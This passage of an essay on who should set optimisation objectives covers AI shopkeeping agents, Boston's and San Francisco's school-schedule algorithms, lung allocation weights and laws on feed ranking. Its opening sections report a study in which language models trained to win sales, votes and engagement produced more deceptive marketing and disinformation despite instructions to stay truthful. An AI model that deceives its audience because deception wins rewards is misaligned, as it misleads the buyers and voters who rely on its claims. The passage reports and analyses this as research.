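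Anthropic changed so much at once that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new emphasis on profit. A Russian summary of the second phase, *Project Vend*, suggests that pressure to make a profit mattered less than new procedures, such as checking prices before making an offer. Selling below cost happens partly because the system doesn't look up the cost, which no target can correct.

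AI systems still have difficulty making a profit in larger businesses. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that Andon Labs handed a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm over to AI agents in April 2026. Both were still losing money in September, partly because of rent and staff costs.

### Training a model to win customers

Anthropic suggested that developers could eventually make models better shopkeepers by rewarding sound business decisions in training, so that they learned to pursue sales as Sonnet 3.7 had learned to be helpful. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried something close to this. Their models competed to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models played the audience and chose between the messages, and the researchers used these choices to train the competing models.

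| Contest | What the training gained | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases, so their importance depends on the starting rates. An increase of 188.6 per cent would raise disinformation from 10 posts in 100 to about 29, or from 1 post in 1,000 to about 3. Populist rhetoric also differs from the rest because calling it a fault in a campaign message is a political judgement, unlike calling a product claim false.

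El and Zou's experiment isolates the effect of the target better than Vending-Bench does, because it compares models before and after training to win. Deception increased along with sales. The simulation may have exaggerated this effect, since the audience could judge only by the messages. Real buyers can return a product that doesn't match its description and warn others, which would make some lies unprofitable, though voters have fewer ways to undo a choice based on false claims.

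The researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful, which is roughly the limit Friedman placed on profit-seeking, but the misconduct appeared anyway. The training rewarded only winning, so a winning message counted as a success even if it broke the rule. A developer could change that by discarding winning messages that contain false claims before training on the rest. She would then have to accept some lost sales and find a way to recognise a pitch that misleads even though every sentence in it is true.

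## Who should choose the objective

A developer may be able to use her knowledge of machine learning to estimate how many sales she will lose by discarding misleading pitches. But she cannot work out from that knowledge whether honesty is worth the lost sales, or whether she should be the one to decide this for the company and its customers.

### Skill and authority

The argument that her skill doesn't entitle her to decide is short:

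1. Choosing an objective involves a value judgement.
2. Skill at optimisation is knowledge of how to find the options that score best on a given objective.
3. That knowledge doesn't show which value judgement is right.
4. So skill at optimisation alone gives nobody the authority to choose an objective for other people.

The authority to choose the objective has to come from something else, such as owning the firm, holding public office or having the consent of the people affected. The argument doesn't show which of these matters most, or that protesters have the authority the engineers lack.

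The optimal decision can depend on who is in charge. Laufer and colleagues imagine a board of directors deciding how to use a company's earnings. Given the same accounts, a board without union representatives might pay dividends to investors, while a board with them might pay employees more. Laufer and colleagues consider it a category error to call something optimal when neither the decision nor the goal is clear. They are most suspicious of the word "optimal" where people dispute the goal, as in university admissions, criminal sentencing and city planning.

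They also cite an explanation of why many financial institutions were slow to adopt programs that choose investments. Using such a program properly meant reorganising the firm, and managers did not want to hand decisions to quantitative analysts. The managers may have been protecting their jobs, but they were right that the change would shift power as well as improve calculations.

Economists who advise governments face the same question on a larger scale. They often rank policies by a social welfare function, a rule that scores each policy by how well off it leaves society. The economist Paul Samuelson thought that society should supply the value judgements and that economists could work out what follows from them, whether or not they agreed. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, points out that society has not supplied a welfare function, so economists make one up. They base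 it partly on guesses about what people value and partly on what is easy to calculate. He also worries that some economists pick a function because it supports a policy they already favour.

Economists have tried to avoid choosing an objective, with little success. In the 1930s and 1940s, many limited themselves to finding policies on the Pareto frontier, which left them unable to compare most of the policies that governments were considering. Others proposed approving a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no compensation takes place.

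Suppose a city can send an extra police patrol to one of two neighbourhoods, each with 1,000 households. Each household would pay $100 for it in the rich neighbourhood and $30 in the poor one. The totals are $100,000 and $30,000, so the test favours the rich neighbourhood. Its residents could pay the poor neighbourhood $30,000 and still be better off, but the test doesn't require them to. The poor households may have offered less only because they have less money. Manski discusses a review of criminal justice research that describes this problem clearly but still recommends the method as a main input to policy.

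He finds a similar gap in climate economics. A leading model selects policies by their effect on total world output over time. A dollar lost in a poor country therefore counts the same as a dollar lost in a rich one, which is a value judgement that is easy to miss. A committee of the American National Academies instead asked for a fair, equitable and just transition away from fossil fuels. But it did not define these terms or say what to do when they conflict with employment or health, so it left most of the judgement to whoever carries out the policy.

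Analysts can still advise on objectives. Hitch thought they had to help clarify them, and analysts can often see a conflict that their clients have missed. A client may also have no settled view. *Optimization Meets Participation*, which concerns the zones that determine which schools children can apply to, observes that people often cannot say what trade-offs they want until they have looked at possible maps. But someone has to decide which maps to show them, and an analyst who picks six out of several thousand has already made much of the choice.

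### Boston's school start times

Boston's 2017 attempt to change school hours shows what can happen when people see the options too late. The city's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that each bus could serve several schools. Nearly three quarters of secondary pupils started by 8 a.m., which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4 p.m., and in winter some walked home in the dark. In a survey, parents and staff most often preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30. But *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) explains that giving every school the same hours would have greatly increased the cost of buses.

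The district asked Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help. Their algorithm searched for schedules that would let teenagers start later, get young children home earlier, reduce racial disparities and save money. In December 2017 the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, voted in principle for the change. The district then published the new times:

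| | Old schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| Schools with a new start time | – | 84% |

Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and about 200 opponents went to a committee meeting, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms". On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the schedule. He wrote in a letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the schedule would have met the district's academic goals but disrupted families more than officials had intended.

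The district's consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman. But it did not make clear how the new times would change individual children's days, and families had no chance to try out the model. Most people will say they want teenagers to sleep more, but that does not mean they agree to collect a six-year-old at 1:15 in the afternoon. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) adds that few parents had understood that later start times for high schools meant earlier ones for elementary schools.

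The dispute over fairness was partly about what to measure. WGBH (2017) reports Chang's argument that the old elementary schedule favoured white pupils, because only 10 per cent of them started before 8 a.m., compared with 31 per cent of Black pupils and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. The new schedule would remove this disparity by raising the share of early starters to just under half in all three groups. The plan looked better across pupils of all ages, since about 54 per cent of each major group would start between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old schedule, white pupils had the largest share in that slot, at 39 per cent.

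Civil rights groups, including the Boston branch of the NAACP, objected that equal start times would not burden families equally. Parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours and less able to pay for after-school care. One parent calculated that care for two children until 6 p.m. cost over $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. The district could have answered this objection by replacing start times with a better measure of fairness. But better data would not have resolved the complaint that families would have to rearrange their lives unless the district also decided to give stability more weight. Michelle Wu, the city council president, proposed doing this with a constraint that no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next.

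The protest was not a reliable measure of what Boston wanted. The MIT team noticed that most of the critics came from wealthier areas, and people with good start times under the old schedule had the most to lose. The teachers' union welcomed the withdrawal but said it would be hard on schools that finished after 4:10 and on families who had looked forward to later high school start times. Nobody had chosen the old schedule by weighing these interests. Chang described it as the result of past decisions.

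By keeping the old times, the city gave up as much as $15 million in savings. It did adopt the team's new bus routes, which removed about 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. The team used the same kind of mathematics for the new times and the new routes, but families saw only the new times as a decision about their lives.

The Regulatory Review quotes Joichi Ito, another MIT professor, who believed people would have accepted the schedule as better overall if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising. He may be right, but this assumes they would have agreed with the algorithm's priorities. A parent could understand the case for teenagers' sleep and still think it wrong to wake a younger child two hours earlier. The essay also considers this possibility, and suggests that people might have chosen more stability, even if it meant less equity, had they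 been able to try early versions of the model.

### San Francisco's spreadsheet

Delarue and Martin tried a different method in San Francisco, whose schools asked for help in December 2020, after California passed a law requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30. They and Zhen Lian describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Producing a schedule had taken about half an hour in Boston. The new program used a rougher estimate of bus costs and took less than a minute. Officials could tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add requirements and see how the schedule and its cost changed.

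Delarue told UVA Darden, his business school, that the team sought schedules "good enough" for the bus budget, not necessarily the best. Officials had thousands of these to explore, so they could consider aims missing from the model, and they found out what they cared about by trying different options. The district changed the hours of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year in transport costs. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of the elementary school families and staff who answered a survey approved.

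The comparison favours the interactive method, but the two cities differed in other ways. San Francisco had to comply with a state law, and its schools were teaching online at the time, so families faced a new routine anyway. The researchers who designed the tools also produced the study. It is also not entirely clear who used the tools. The summary of the study mentions policymakers, whereas Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, say that principals and parents used them too. If only officials used them, the method helped officials choose well on behalf of families but did not let families choose for themselves.

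Drossman and colleagues tested whether an AI system could take over the analyst's side of such a conversation. They simplified the San Francisco problem to ten schools and three start times, which still allows 59,049 schedules. Language models played principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden utility function, and talked to another model that could run an optimiser. In 65 per cent of almost 3,500 conversations, the simulated person ended up with the best schedule by their own utility function. The figure was 17 per cent when the simulated person had only one exchange and tried to explain everything at once.

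This is good evidence that a single statement of what someone wants leaves a lot out. It is weaker evidence about how people form their values, because each simulated person had a complete utility function from the start and only had to communicate it. The experiment also served one person at a time, so a parent and a transport official could each get their favourite schedule from it, and the district would still have to choose between the two schedules.

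### Points for lungs

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, a national network has to decide which patient gets the first offer. In March 2023 it introduced a composite score out of 100, which it calculates for each patient and each donor. Unlike Boston's priorities, its weights are public:

| Goal | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Urgency: the patient is likely to die soon without a transplant | 25 |
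| Survival: the patient is likely to live for five years after one | 25 |
| Access for patients who are hard to match because of blood type, height or antibodies | 15 |
| Access for patients under 18 | 20 |
| Access for people who once donated an organ | 5 |
| Efficiency: the lungs have less far to travel | 10 |

Each line contains a judgement that surgeons cannot make from medical knowledge alone. Being under 18 is worth 20 points, four fifths of the gap in points between the least and most urgent patients. Urgency and survival now count equally, but the network's previous formula, used since 2005, gave urgency twice as much weight.

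To see how much this can matter, suppose two patients differ only on those two goals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first rates 0.8 for urgency and 0.4 for survival, and the second rates 0.5 and 0.8. With 25 points for each goal, the second patient wins by 32.5 to 30. If the same 50 points were split two to one in favour of urgency, the first would win by 33.3 to 30. (The old formula also measured survival over one year instead of five, so this isolates the change in weights.)

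The network invited patients, donors' families, medical staff and the general public to help set the weights. Participants compared the goals in pairs and said how much more important one was than the other. If someone thinks urgency is three times as important as distance to the hospital, and distance is twice as important as height, the three goals get weights in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, or about 67, 22 and 11 per cent. To be consistent, she should also say that urgency is six times as important as height. If she says it is only twice as important, she can revise her answers.

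"Urgency is more important than distance", like "equal weights" at the delivery firm, means little until someone specifies how large a difference in urgency outweighs how many miles. The committee in charge therefore also used simulations of how many patients would die waiting and how far lungs would travel under different weights. An MIT group that included Bertsimas built a tool for exploring these trade-offs. The network then published a full proposal in 2021, collected comments, and approved it that December.

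The transplant network soon had to revise its score for allocating lungs. Patients with blood type O can take lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. After the launch, monitoring showed that type O patients were getting fewer transplants than the designers had intended, and in September 2023 the network changed the points for blood type in their favour. People could agree on this correction quickly because they had already agreed on its aim and the formula was public.

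Lung allocation had advantages that Boston lacked. Few patients could tell from the weights that they would lose, whereas every family in Boston could look up its school. The old lung rules were also already a formula, so nobody could object to using one. Publishing the weights did not make them correct, but someone who thinks that 20 points for being under 18 is too many can see exactly what she disagrees with and which committee to write to.

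### Laws on ranking and design

No public body has set weights for social media feeds in this way. Laws and courts have mostly intervened at other points:

| Rule | What it governs |
|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Disclosure: platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems |
| Article 38 of the same act | User choice: the largest platforms must offer an option that does not use profiling |
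| Articles 34 and 35 | Harm: the largest platforms must assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's and New York's laws of 2024 on "addictive feeds" | Parents' choice: minors get a personalised feed only with parental consent |
| Lawsuits over negligent design | Harm: companies may have to pay for injuries |

Article 27 requires a platform to say which criteria matter most in deciding what people see, and why they matter as much as they do. A platform could comply by explaining that it favours posts likely to start conversations. Facebook's users would learn something about "meaningful social interactions" from that explanation, but not that a comment was worth thirty likes or that the company knew about the effect on angry posts.

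The profiling option applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. It lets people leave the personalised feed but has no effect on those who stay. The experiments with chronological feeds suggest that leaving may not undo what the ranker has done. A user who rejects profiling still has no say in the ranker's objective. The company could offer her a choice of objectives, such as fewer insults or more news, but the article doesn't require it.

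The Digital Services Act's duty to reduce risks comes closer to regulating what a platform optimises. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the act because it was addictive. The Commission pointed to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender, and said that TikTok had not done enough to protect users' well-being. TikTok disputed this. Even a final decision against TikTok would leave it free to maximise viewing time within whatever limits the Commission set.

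The American state laws work mainly through defaults. In California, a service needs a parent's consent to give a user it knows to be a minor a feed based on the user's past behaviour. A trade group challenged the law as a restriction on speech, but in 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand for now. A separate California law requires companion chatbots, among other things, to remind minors to take a break at least every three hours, but developers may still choose whichever version of the chatbot brings the most users back.

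In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their services had addicted her as a child. Damages work like the fine in the overcharging example, so a company may keep a harmful feature if it earns more than the lawsuits cost. Damages could greatly change the company's behaviour without changing its objective.

Governments have good reasons not to write the objective themselves. A ministry that could set the weight on political posts could use it against its critics. Rules for allocating donor lungs apply to a single scarce resource that everyone wants for the same purpose, whereas people use a feed for gossip, news and work. Limits and disclosure let companies try different aims, but they also leave that choice to people the users did not appoint.

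### Delay, capture and voting on weights

Choosing an objective publicly takes time. The transplant network committed itself to this kind of score in 2018 and began using it more than four years later. A social media company may change its ranking several times a week, so a public body could not approve each change. The public body could instead approve decisions that need revisiting less often, such as which harms to measure and how much engagement the company should be willing to lose to reduce them, and leave the engineers to adjust the formula.

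Organised groups can also capture a consultation. People who answer questions about lung allocation are unlikely to be a random sample of the public, and transplant hospitals have their own interests in how far organs travel. In Boston, parents with the time and confidence to attend meetings had more influence than those working an evening shift. Inviting a random sample of people and paying them to attend would help. Leaving the choice to a company or an analyst doesn't remove the risk of capture, because one party then controls the choice from the start.

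The method of combining people's answers affects how easily they can manipulate the result. Suppose five owners of the delivery firm say a point of satisfaction is worth $500, $800, $1,300, $1,500 and $3,000 a week. The average is $1,420. If the last owner exaggerates and says $10,000, the average rises to $2,820. The median is $1,300 in both cases, so exaggerating gains him nothing.

The median also avoids the problem in Arrow's impossibility theorem here. If each owner prefers prices closer to his own figure, $1,300 beats every other price in a majority vote. For example, the three owners with the lowest figures prefer $1,300 to $1,500. These preferences follow a single scale, from low prices to high, so they cannot produce the circular majorities that Condorcet found.

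If the owners have to set two or more prices at once, such as one for satisfaction and one for speed, their votes can go in circles again. They could vote on each price separately, but what someone wants to pay for speed may depend on the price of satisfaction. They could also rate how strongly they feel, as the participants in the lung exercise did. That uses more information than rankings, but it treats one person's "three times as important" as equal to another's.

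An executive who sets the weights alone avoids the problem of combining people's views, because only hers count. In Arrow's terms, she is a dictator, which his non-dictatorship condition rules out. She still has to combine her own criteria, and the people affected have no more reason to accept her weights than she would have to accept theirs.
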